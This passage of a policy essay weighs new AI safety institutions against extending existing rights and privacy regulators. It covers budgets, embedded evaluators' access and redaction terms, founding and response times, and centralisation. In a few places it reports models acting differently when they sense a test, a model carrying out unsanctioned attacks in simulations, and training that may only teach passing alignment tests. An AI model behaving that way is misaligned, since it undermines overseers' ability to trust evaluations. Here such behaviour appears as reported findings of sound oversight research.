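In 2023 the British government gave £100 million to its Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the institute later that year. In February 2024 it announced £10 million to prepare the country's existing regulators for AI. Regulators in fields from telecoms to medicines had to share that sum, and a House of Commons committee soon called it clearly insufficient. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because ministers at first also wanted the taskforce to build up Britain's own AI capability. By 2025, though, the institute was receiving about £66 million a year.

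The Equality and Human Rights Commission had about £17 million in 2023–24 for all its work, from disability access to equal pay. AISI reported that one of its grant programmes, the Alignment Project, had alone reached £27 million by February 2026 with the help of outside partners. The programme pays for research on making AI systems act as people intend.

AI staff numbers differ in the same way. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, is among the larger ones in Europe, with just under 300 posts in 2023. When it set up an AI department that January, it planned for five people, including both lawyers and engineers. The technical team at the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) had more than 30 researchers by May 2024.

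Premise 3 therefore accurately describes most rights bodies. The CNIL needed the five people to advise French companies on privacy law, and they could not also have kept up a monitoring study like the December one.

### Hiring, lending and pooling

AISI's history suggests that the gap in expertise is due to money, not institutional type. The British government had no team like it in early 2023. By February 2024, AISI had recruited leaders from the AI company DeepMind and from Oxford, and had hired 23 researchers since October. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a separate agency. If an ordinary ministry could build such a team in about a year, a privacy regulator with £100 million might have done the same.

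A regulator can also borrow expertise. AISI has publicly released its main testing software, Inspect, and in May 2026 it agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office. An equality body could ask for similar help, although borrowed software would not give it a security clearance or access to an unreleased model.

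Pooling specialists is harder to use as an objection to the argument. There are too few specialists for each of Europe's equality bodies to hire 30, so the bodies would have to share a team. That team would need a host, its own compute and secure premises, so it would look much like a purpose-built institution, even if it legally belonged to an older one.

The specialists' lead in expertise is also smaller than their budgets suggest. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new and researchers understand their limits poorly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, goes further, arguing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A company can report good scores on an alignment test, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training only taught the model to pass it. Cotra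 worries that talk of "auditing" implies a more mature science than exists. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, likewise reports doubts about the state of the science and about the field's independence.

If nobody has mature expertise, a rights body has less to catch up on. But the institutions that test models now are learning how to do it, so a rights body that waits for settled methods may fall further behind.

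### What fairness auditors bring

Fairness researchers were auditing commercial AI systems before most of today's safety institutes existed. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, using a set of faces they had assembled to balance gender and skin tone. The programs did well on average, but had error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with less than 1% for lighter-skinned men. A follow-up audit found that the companies named in the paper had since reduced their errors.

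A safety evaluator has the same problem with averages. A model may behave well in 10,000 ordinary conversations and badly in the few situations that matter, so someone has to choose the cases that would expose a failure.

Equality bodies and researchers also use matched pairs, such as two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The same design can show whether a model behaves better when it appears to be under test, if the researcher keeps the task the same and changes only the clues that suggest a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that earlier joint work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour.

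This weakens premise 3, but only for one part of expertise. Buolamwini and Gebru could work from outside the companies, using products that anybody could buy, and they published without asking the companies' permission. Somebody who wants to know what a model did during training needs access inside the company that trained it.

### Who lets the assessors in

One objection is that purpose-built bodies' need for access will lead to capture, meaning that they come to serve the industry they watch. The companies own the models and employ many of the people who understand them. AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft, and it hires from the same small pool as the companies. Even so, AISI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

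Arrangements that began in autumn 2026 allow a closer test because many of their terms are public. The assessors are private organisations, so they have the same dependence as a new public body but no state backing.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator in September. In October a METR team started work inside the company, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but the pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).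 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access falls short of an employee's. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) includes Apollo's terms on redaction.

| Assessor | Access | Right to publish | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | METR may publish, and Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls within them |
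| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Two public reports | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal; OpenAI approves the staff | Transluce controls its report | OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

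Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it could also keep an embarrassing result out of the news until after a product launch.

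Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and whatever authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has acknowledged that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

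Three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave critics some support. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

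In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a less certain private version of the report, in which the central estimate was just below two and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

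An assessor fully under Anthropic's influence would probably not have published any of this. Anthropic controls the evidence but not the verdict. Its control is still a serious limit, because readers have to trust METR's judgement, and Cotra criticises the field for relying on judgements that no outsider can check.

Redaction was less of a problem earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Apart from a few noted exceptions, they redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Perhaps companies redact more when assessors see more that a competitor would want to know, though two reports are too few to establish that.

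Evaluators can also depend on developers for money. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its compute. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Accenture is paid by Anthropic, the company it assesses, and is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, more than twice what AISI was receiving in 2025. If public funding does not grow, private firms with commercial ties to the developers may end up with much of the expertise.

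Goodfire's role at OpenAI is closer to that of a supplier. Its researchers study the inner workings of OpenAI's models and share their findings mainly with OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work, useful but not a check on the company.

How much this weakens the case for a purpose-built institution depends on the powers its founders give it. AISI has no more right to access an unreleased model than METR does, so a company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. The EU's AI Office does not need the developer's consent to access a model once it falls within the AI Act. Critics of rights bodies tend to overlook that governments fund these bodies, that many have legal powers to obtain documents, and that their staff are less likely to share an office with the people they investigate. A legislature could give a new institution the same protections, or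 give an existing one the specialists it lacks.

Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, the full, unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The published terms do not mention sending them to any government. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Anthropic may therefore produce the first detailed plan for making evaluators independent of AI companies.

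## Whether rights and fairness bodies can act fast enough

Premise 4 is that rights and fairness bodies are too slow to deal with catastrophic risk. Even a skilled evaluator with full access to a model is little help if the warning comes after the damage. In July 2026 Guterres complained in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* that nobody, including the people building AI, could keep up with its deployment. If he is right, nearly every public institution has the same problem.

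"Too slow" can also refer to three different lengths of time:

- founding time: how long it takes to get from a serious proposal to a working institution
- rule time: how long it takes to make or change a rule
- response time: how long it takes, after an incident or a warning sign, for somebody with authority to act

Parliaments legislate slowly on AI, but this is a matter of rule time, the time it takes to make rules. A fire brigade may take years to set up and still reach a burning house in ten minutes. Slow legislation therefore doesn't show that existing regulators would respond slowly in an emergency.

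Suppose a test shows that a model gives real help with making a pathogen, or some other warning sign appears. An existing body that already has the necessary powers acts in time if it responds before the harm occurs. If it lacks those powers, the legislature must change the law and the body must then respond, all before the harm occurs. A new institution must be founded and then respond within the same period. Founding one by statute usually takes longer than changing an existing body's powers, because it requires hiring people as well as passing a law. Once the warning sign has appeared, a new institution is therefore quicker only if it responds fast enough to make up for its later start.

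### How long it takes to found an institution

The IAEA grew out of a speech that President Dwight Eisenhower gave to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. Its statute came into force in July 1957, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016). The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections, took much longer. The Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance* dates the start of negotiations to 1980. It took 12 years to agree on a text and almost five more to bring the treaty into force, based on dates from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

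According to ALLAI's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on AI* (2024), work on the Council of Europe's AI convention began in September 2019 with a committee to study whether such a treaty was feasible. The UN set up its scientific panel more quickly. Governments promised to create it in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly settled its terms of reference in August 2025. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, gives 12 February 2026 as the start of the members' terms.

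Britain was quicker still. It announced the funding for its AI taskforce on 24 April 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's briefing *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023). The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

| Institution or treaty | Starting point | Founding text agreed | In force or at work | Months elapsed |
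|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 8 December 1953 (Eisenhower's speech) | 23 October 1956 | 29 July 1957 | 44 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 (start of negotiations) | 3 September 1992 | 29 April 1997 | About 200 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | September 2019 (first committee) | 17 May 2024 | Not yet in force | 87 by December 2026 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 22 September 2024 (Global Digital Compact) | 26 August 2025 | 12 February 2026 | 17 |
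| UK taskforce and institute | 24 April 2023 (funding announced) | No statute | 2 November 2023 | 6 |

The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the convention takes effect three months after it has five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count toward those three. Even if four more ratifications had arrived in December 2026, the convention could not have taken effect before April 2027. Until it takes effect, its duties on testing and on considering bans are not binding as treaty law.

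These figures probably make international institutions look faster than they are. The starting points are partly arbitrary, and a successful proposal often follows a failed one. The General Assembly set up a commission on the international control of atomic energy in January 1946, but the talks collapsed. If we count from then, the IAEA took eleven and a half years to create. The table also omits whatever states tried to create but never did. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 about 100 countries tried and failed to start treaty negotiations, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

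The British institute was fast partly because the government relied so little on legislation. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Ministers had modelled it on the taskforce that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government promised it the same "agility and delegated authority". When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed one AI researcher, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*. After almost eight months of operation, the institute reported that it had begun testing advanced models before release, but it had no power to delay a release.

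A body with such powers normally needs legislation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, which gives the AI Office its authority over models, in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. Australia announced its AI regulator within months of learning about the Medicare breach, but does not expect legislation until 2027. Britain took six months to found a body that studies dangerous models, which is poor evidence of how quickly a government can found one with the power to stop them.

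Disasters can shorten all these times. The US Congress created the Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states negotiated a treaty requiring them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The treaty took effect by the end of October, about as fast as Britain set up its institute, even though it was a binding international agreement.

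Chernobyl complicates the case for a new institution, though. The response was fast because it extended an existing body, the IAEA, which hosted the negotiations. It also came after the accident, and a government that waits for a comparable AI disaster before founding an institution may act too late to prevent the catastrophe it feared.

### How long rules and cases take

Rights bodies are slow by most official measures. In 2023, the EEOC, the US agency that handles workplace discrimination, took about 11 months on average to investigate and resolve a charge. The EEOC says mediation usually takes less than three months, but both sides must agree to it.

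Cross-border data protection investigations in Europe have often taken years, according to *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. An EU regulation will limit them to 15 months, or 12 in simple cases. Digital Watch's *New EU rules aim to accelerate GDPR complaint handling* adds that authorities can take another 12 months in particularly complex cases. A case about a frontier model would very likely be complex, so its limit could be 27 months.

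The regulation, which is meant to make the EU's privacy regulators work faster, was itself slow to make. The Commission opened its consultation on 24 February 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Regulation laying down additional procedural rules relating to the enforcement of GDPR*. The new limits apply from 2 April 2027, as eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* reports. The process will have taken 49 months from consultation to application, longer than it took to found the IAEA.

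These figures don't support premise 4, because a rights body can act before a case ends. A discrimination case takes months partly because the employer has a right to see and answer the evidence, and a worker seeking compensation can usually wait. Emergencies have separate procedures. In June 2022 the European Court of Human Rights took a day to tell Britain not to put an Iraqi asylum seeker on a flight to Rwanda.

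Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has used such a power against an AI company. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later the Garante, citing the leak among other problems, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. Service resumed about four weeks later, after OpenAI had made changes. The Garante did not finish its full investigation until December 2024, 21 months after the leak, but in an emergency the speed of the first order matters more than the length of the case.

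No purpose-built institution has a record comparable to the Garante's in forcing a major AI company to withdraw a product within days. The Garante would have had much weaker grounds to intervene against a model that could help make a weapon but had not leaked anyone's data. That limit comes from its mandate (premise 2) rather than its speed.

Response time also depends on how soon an agency learns of the problem. In the Medicare case, the government did not know about the breach for almost twelve weeks, and even perfect emergency powers would not have shortened that delay.

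### What the pace of AI means for regulators

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments on its own. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%, while humans could solve every environment, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

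OpenAI also measures how much of its own research its agents can do. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed without help 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Both changes happened in less time than an average discrimination case takes. Someone who complained to the EEOC about hiring software in March 2026 would, at the 2023 average, get a result around February 2027. By then the vendor might have replaced the model behind the software more than once. That matters a great deal if the aim is to decide whether the current model is safe, though not much for compensation, since the old model harmed the applicant.

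The scores are weak evidence about *W*, the time between a warning sign and the harm. A model that masters puzzle environments is more generally capable, but its score does not show whether it can help with a pathogen, or how long a criminal would take to use it for that. The trend also cannot be assumed to continue in a straight line. The test's designers chose problems that the models of early 2026 could not do, so a few missing skills may account for much of the jump. And a success rate that has doubled from 23% to 46% can double only once more, because it cannot exceed 100%.

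OpenAI's average also combines very different success rates. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. A regulator worried about one dangerous skill needs the success rate for that skill.

Still, the OpenAI figures bear on speed in a way the ARC scores do not, because the tasks are part of making better AI. As a simplified calculation, suppose that all research consisted of such tasks, one after another, that the agents did their 46% instantly, and that people did the rest at their usual pace. Research would then take 54% as long, so it would go about 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). With March's 23%, the factor would be 1.3. At the October rate, the 44 months it took to found the IAEA would be enough time for about 81 months of research at the old pace. The real effect could be much smaller,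 since people have to choose and check the tasks and some experiments take a long time to run. It could also be larger if the agents did work that nobody had time for before.

The safest inference is that information about AI models goes out of date quickly. An evaluation from the spring was a poor guide to the best models by the autumn, and a rule that names a particular test may be out of date before it takes effect. This is a problem for any regulator that relies on detailed legislation, even a new one. It favours institutions that can change their tests without asking a parliament, which AISI can do and a privacy regulator can also do if it has the staff.

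### Founding a body before anyone needs it

Defenders of premise 4 have a good reply to the long founding times. Governments could found the institution now and give it standing powers that take effect when a model crosses a threshold. *F* would then drop out of the inequality above, because the institution would already exist when the warning sign appeared.

The chemical weapons treaty offers a partial precedent. According to UNODA, states set up a preparatory commission to work out detailed procedures before the treaty came into force. This did not speed up ratification, but it meant that the first inspections could begin in June 1997, soon after the treaty took effect that April.

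The EU's AI Act already contains a trigger that imposes extra duties on developers without another vote. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will.

Choosing the threshold is difficult. Compute is fairly easy to count, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. A capability threshold would track the danger more closely but be harder to measure. If a treaty had set its trigger at 80% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra would have crossed it that November on one setup but not on the other. This problem already arises in practice, since it is uncertain whether Anthropic's models have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

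It therefore matters who can revise the threshold. The Commission can change the EU's figure itself unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, a period either can extend to six. If states wrote the number into the treaty itself, changing it could take years of negotiation and ratification. A workable design would put the duty in the treaty and leave the number to a technical committee, though states that distrust one another may be reluctant to give a committee that much power.

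The larger difficulty is that this reply applies equally well to existing institutions. A legislature can give standing powers to a data protection authority or a product safety regulator in advance, and *M* then drops out just as *F* does. The Garante's emergency power was in law for years before ChatGPT existed. The reply supports acting early but doesn't settle who should hold the powers.

So premise 4 holds for the ordinary casework of rights bodies but not for their emergency procedures. It does not support creating a new treaty body, because founding one would probably take longer than the delays it was meant to reduce. The case for national institutions is stronger, if governments accept weak powers at the start or legislate before a crisis.

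### A framework within a year

At the Barbados summit on 23 November 2026, António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework "within the next year", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). A year is plenty of time to meet the milder request he also made at the close of the summit, which was for governments to "begin discussions" on such a framework, as reported in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

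The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that cannot yet do these things themselves. Xinhua reported that Guterres also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The next day, at the Security Council, he asked for common baselines for frontier systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

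Whether a year is realistic depends on the legal form. The General Assembly took 11 months to go from promising a scientific panel to setting its terms of reference, so a non-binding resolution that sets out common tests and asks states to report incidents could be ready by November 2027. A treaty with inspectors would have to take over two and a half years less than the IAEA did. The Chernobyl treaty was faster, but it required little more from states than information, and they had just seen what happened without it.

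Politics makes the deadline harder to meet. An AFP report carried by The Express Tribune called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead in AI. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor, whom governments had not chosen when he spoke, will have to hold them to the deadline.

At the same summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said it had to be a condition of the sale. Writing this condition into its next contract would let a government respond faster without a new institution. The switch would not stop the model from running elsewhere, and a country the size of Barbados might struggle to get a frontier developer to sign.

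## Extending existing bodies, linking them, or founding new ones

The framework that Guterres asked for in Barbados could rest on an existing institution, several institutions working together, or a new one. If extending existing bodies would not close the gap, as premise 5 states, only the third option remains. The failings of equality bodies and privacy regulators are not enough to establish that premise.

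### Three ways to fill a gap

Extending a body means changing its charter, powers or budget so that it can take on a new task. Linking bodies means leaving the work with several of them and giving them a way to divide it, share information and settle conflicts. Founding a body means creating a new one with its own charter and staff.

Maas and Villalobos's review, *International AI Institutions*, includes proposals to extend existing bodies, link them, and found new ones. Some researchers would change the mandate or composition of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes technical standards for electrical and electronic equipment, to give it a stronger role in AI. Others would add a coordinating committee on AI to the G20, the forum of major economies. Maas and Villalobos count this as adapting the G20, though such a committee would mostly link other bodies. In 2023 Mulgan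 and colleagues proposed a new Global AI Observatory, which would keep a standard database of AI incidents and a register of the most important systems, help countries draft laws, and publish an annual report.

The options overlap more than premise 5 suggests. Maas and Villalobos use "institution" for anything from the World Trade Organization (WTO) to a treaty's secretariat or an informal group such as the G7, so a "new institution" might be as small as an office with a few officials. They also raise the possibility of a new body that mainly directs the AI work of older ones, which could be supported both by people who want to link existing bodies and by people who want to found a new one.

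The review also describes how a large government can regulate at home and rely on the effects abroad, an option that the argument for purpose-built institutions leaves out. A company that has to follow EU rules to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere, and controls on chip exports affect foreign developers directly. This approach requires no international body, but it has little effect on a developer that neither sells in the regulating country nor needs its chips.

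### Which jobs nobody does

Ho and colleagues first identified eight functions that might be needed internationally and noted which ones existing bodies had started on. They then grouped the functions into four model institutions. Four of the paper's eleven contributors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that some of these institutions would oversee.

| Function | International efforts listed in 2023 | Model institution |
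|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support safety research | None | AI Safety Project |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | OECD, Global Partnership on AI, G7, International Telecommunication Union | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Develop frontier AI | None | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Distribute AI and help countries use it | None | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Set safety norms and standards | International Organization for Standardization, IEC | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
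| Help countries apply the standards | None | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Monitor compliance | None | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Control inputs such as chips | Export controls on semiconductors | Advanced AI Governance Organization |

No international body performed five of the eight functions. Some of those gaps have since narrowed. AISI funds safety research with outside partners, and the EU's AI Office can check whether developers follow EU law. Nobody monitors compliance with a worldwide safety standard, and nobody can until governments agree on one.

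Ho and colleagues also rated how far each function would serve four goals. They rated monitoring as a definite need for managing rivalry between states, but only as a "maybe" for making development and use safe. This makes sense, because foreign inspectors add little if a government polices its own developers properly, whereas two governments that suspect each other of cheating both need someone to check. The case for an international inspector is therefore strongest between rival states, where agreement is also hardest to reach.

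The Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science of AI, as the IPCC does for climate. It would have little published research to assess, and governments might try to influence its conclusions. Ho and colleagues thought less formal advisory panels might keep up better with AI. The AI Safety Project would bring together researchers and compute, as CERN does for physics. It could struggle to get access to companies' models, and it might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories with the most advanced models.

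The Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI for countries that could not afford it. One precedent is Gavi, a partnership that negotiates bulk vaccine purchases for poor countries. The Collaborative could offer access as a reward to governments that accept stricter rules. But it could spread the danger along with the benefits, because a general-purpose model that protects power grids from attack may also help somebody attack them.

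The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues suggested an incentive from aviation, where states can refuse flights from countries that the UN's civil aviation agency has not certified. Governments could likewise refuse to import AI from countries whose regulation did not meet the standards. The organisation would also have to keep revising which models it covers, because a frontier model may be outdated and widely available a year later.

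Ho and colleagues left open whether existing or new institutions should fill these roles, so none of this directly supports premise 5. Their list of functions shows that work is going undone, but a defender of the argument still has to explain why the IEC, the OECD or another existing organisation could not do it.

### What history suggests about centralising

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) addresses its title question using the history of trade, environmental and arms treaties. It defines centralisation as the degree to which one global institution coordinates or regulates a set of issues. Trade is highly centralised under the WTO, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

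Their question differs slightly from that of premise 5, because governments could centralise by giving an existing organisation authority over the rest, and a new agency without such authority would add one more body to a crowded field. Their criteria still apply, because most people who want a powerful new AI agency want it to be the central one.

One argument for centralisation is that a single institution can have more political power than several separate ones. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which created a problem for climate treaties because they are potent greenhouse gases. No organisation had the authority to resolve the conflict, and governments corrected it only with the Kigali Amendment, almost three decades after the protocol. The WTO, by contrast, is so powerful that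 negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Cihon and colleagues cite this as evidence of power, but it should worry people who care about rights. If a central AI agency were as powerful, negotiators might drop rules on discrimination that seemed to conflict with its safety standards.

A single organisation is also more efficient. Running one secretariat costs less than running ten, and a small country or a charity can send people to one set of meetings more easily than to several. Separate organisations also each have to hire their own experts, and few are available.

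One argument against centralisation is that negotiations among many parties are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the number of parties, because the later negotiators also dealt with services and intellectual property and created the WTO itself. But Cihon and colleagues also expected talks on AI to be slow because negotiations over a new technology tend to take longer when a few states have much more at stake than others, or when companies know far more than governments do.

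A central institution can also be brittle, meaning that it fails badly when circumstances change or an interest group captures it. Capture is easier because lobbyists have only one organisation to win over. Adapting can also be hard. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great difficulty reforming its procedures in the 1990s. A conspicuous failure could discredit later and better proposals, and an institution that survives without achieving anything can block them. A group of separate bodies fails completely only if all of them fail at once. Cihon and colleagues did not think brittleness was inevitable, since a founding treaty could include an expiry date or regular renegotiation, or let members add new areas of work one at a time.

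Agreements rarely have both many members and strict rules. The negotiators of the Paris Agreement on climate limited its legal obligations so that the US president could join without Senate approval, but the United States later withdrew.

Forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body suits it best, can help or harm. Rich countries moved intellectual property from the UN's trade and development conference to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of poorer countries. But campaigners and sympathetic governments used the same tactic to ban landmines, negotiating the Ottawa Treaty outside the UN's forum on conventional weapons after talks there stalled. In AI, Canada and France proposed an international panel in 2018, and the negotiations moved to the OECD after the United States blocked the panel at the G7.

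Cihon and colleagues thought that a well-designed central body could be desirable, but that a badly designed one that nobody could replace would be worse than fragmentation. They did not recommend either structure outright.

### Setting a threshold for dangerous capabilities

Suppose governments want one shared rule for models that give people without training in biology more than a set amount of help with making a pathogen. Developers would have to report such a model and could not release it until they had fixed the problem. Somebody has to design the test, set the threshold, revise both as models improve, and enforce the rule. The table compares extending the IEC, linking national institutes such as AISI, and founding a treaty organisation.

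| Criterion | Extend the IEC | Link national AI institutes | Found a treaty organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political power | Low, since its standards bind nobody until a law adopts them | Only as much as each country's law provides | High if the United States and China both join |
| Efficiency | Has staff and procedures, but would need biosecurity specialists | Every institute needs its own specialists | One team serves all members |
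| Speed | Often years for each standard | Possibly months for a common test | Years to found, then fast if a committee can change the level |
| Brittleness | Members can revise a bad standard, but slowly | One institute can correct another's mistake | A mistake affects every member |
| Breadth and depth | Many countries, voluntary rules | Few countries, possibly strict rules | Members must choose between the two |
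| Forum shopping | Governments can ignore the standard | Developers may favour the most lenient institute | Hard for members, easy for countries that stay out |

Different parts of the job suit different options. The IEC's committees include experts from companies in many countries, so they could define terms and reporting formats. They should probably not handle the test itself, because a good test would involve details of pathogens that no government wants to circulate widely. A few institutes with security clearance could design it together.

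They would have less success with enforcement. Where access is voluntary, as it is for AISI, a developer that expected a bad result from one institute could offer its model to another. The EU's AI Office has legal powers, but not over a model that an American company uses only inside its own laboratory. Only a legislature with authority over the developer can close that gap. A treaty could oblige governments to pass the necessary laws, but they could also do so without one.

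The treaty organisation has a clear advantage once the US and Chinese governments each want proof that the other is applying the same threshold. Neither is likely to trust the other's national institute. They might accept tests by an organisation in which both had a say, provided that its inspectors could carry them out without passing secrets to a competitor.

### The case for a regime complex

In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine, Taddeo and Floridi (2024) argued for strengthening the existing weak regime complex. They thought AI was too central to competition between states, international institutions worked too poorly, and governments disagreed too much about priorities for an ambitious new institution to succeed soon. They considered better coordination and more capacity for existing bodies more realistic and more flexible. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial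 Intelligence*, a paper for the US think tank the Carnegie Endowment, Klein and Patrick (2024) likewise expected a patchwork of institutions with different functions and thought no single organisation could cover the whole field.

History offers some support. Trade rules began as scattered agreements that gradually merged into the WTO, although this took decades. Cihon and colleagues also point out that a powerful country may join one narrow agreement when it would refuse a comprehensive one. Some scholars think the Asia-Pacific Partnership, a US-led climate group, helped by securing non-binding commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

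But a regime complex works only if its members notice the problems that none of them is addressing. Cihon and colleagues suggested monitoring whether the rules of different bodies conflict, whether the bodies coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. They already knew of two gaps in 2020, since international law did not clearly cover either AI-enabled cyberwarfare or machines that outperform people at every task.

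The record since then is poor by the last of those tests. The Council of Europe and the EU wrote AI rules at about the same time, and their similar exemptions for research and defence left the same gap. A single institution might not have done better, because European governments negotiated both texts and wanted those exemptions. They would probably have asked for them in a new agency's charter too. Cihon and colleagues made the general point that the problem may be geopolitical rather than structural.

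### The UN's choice in 2024

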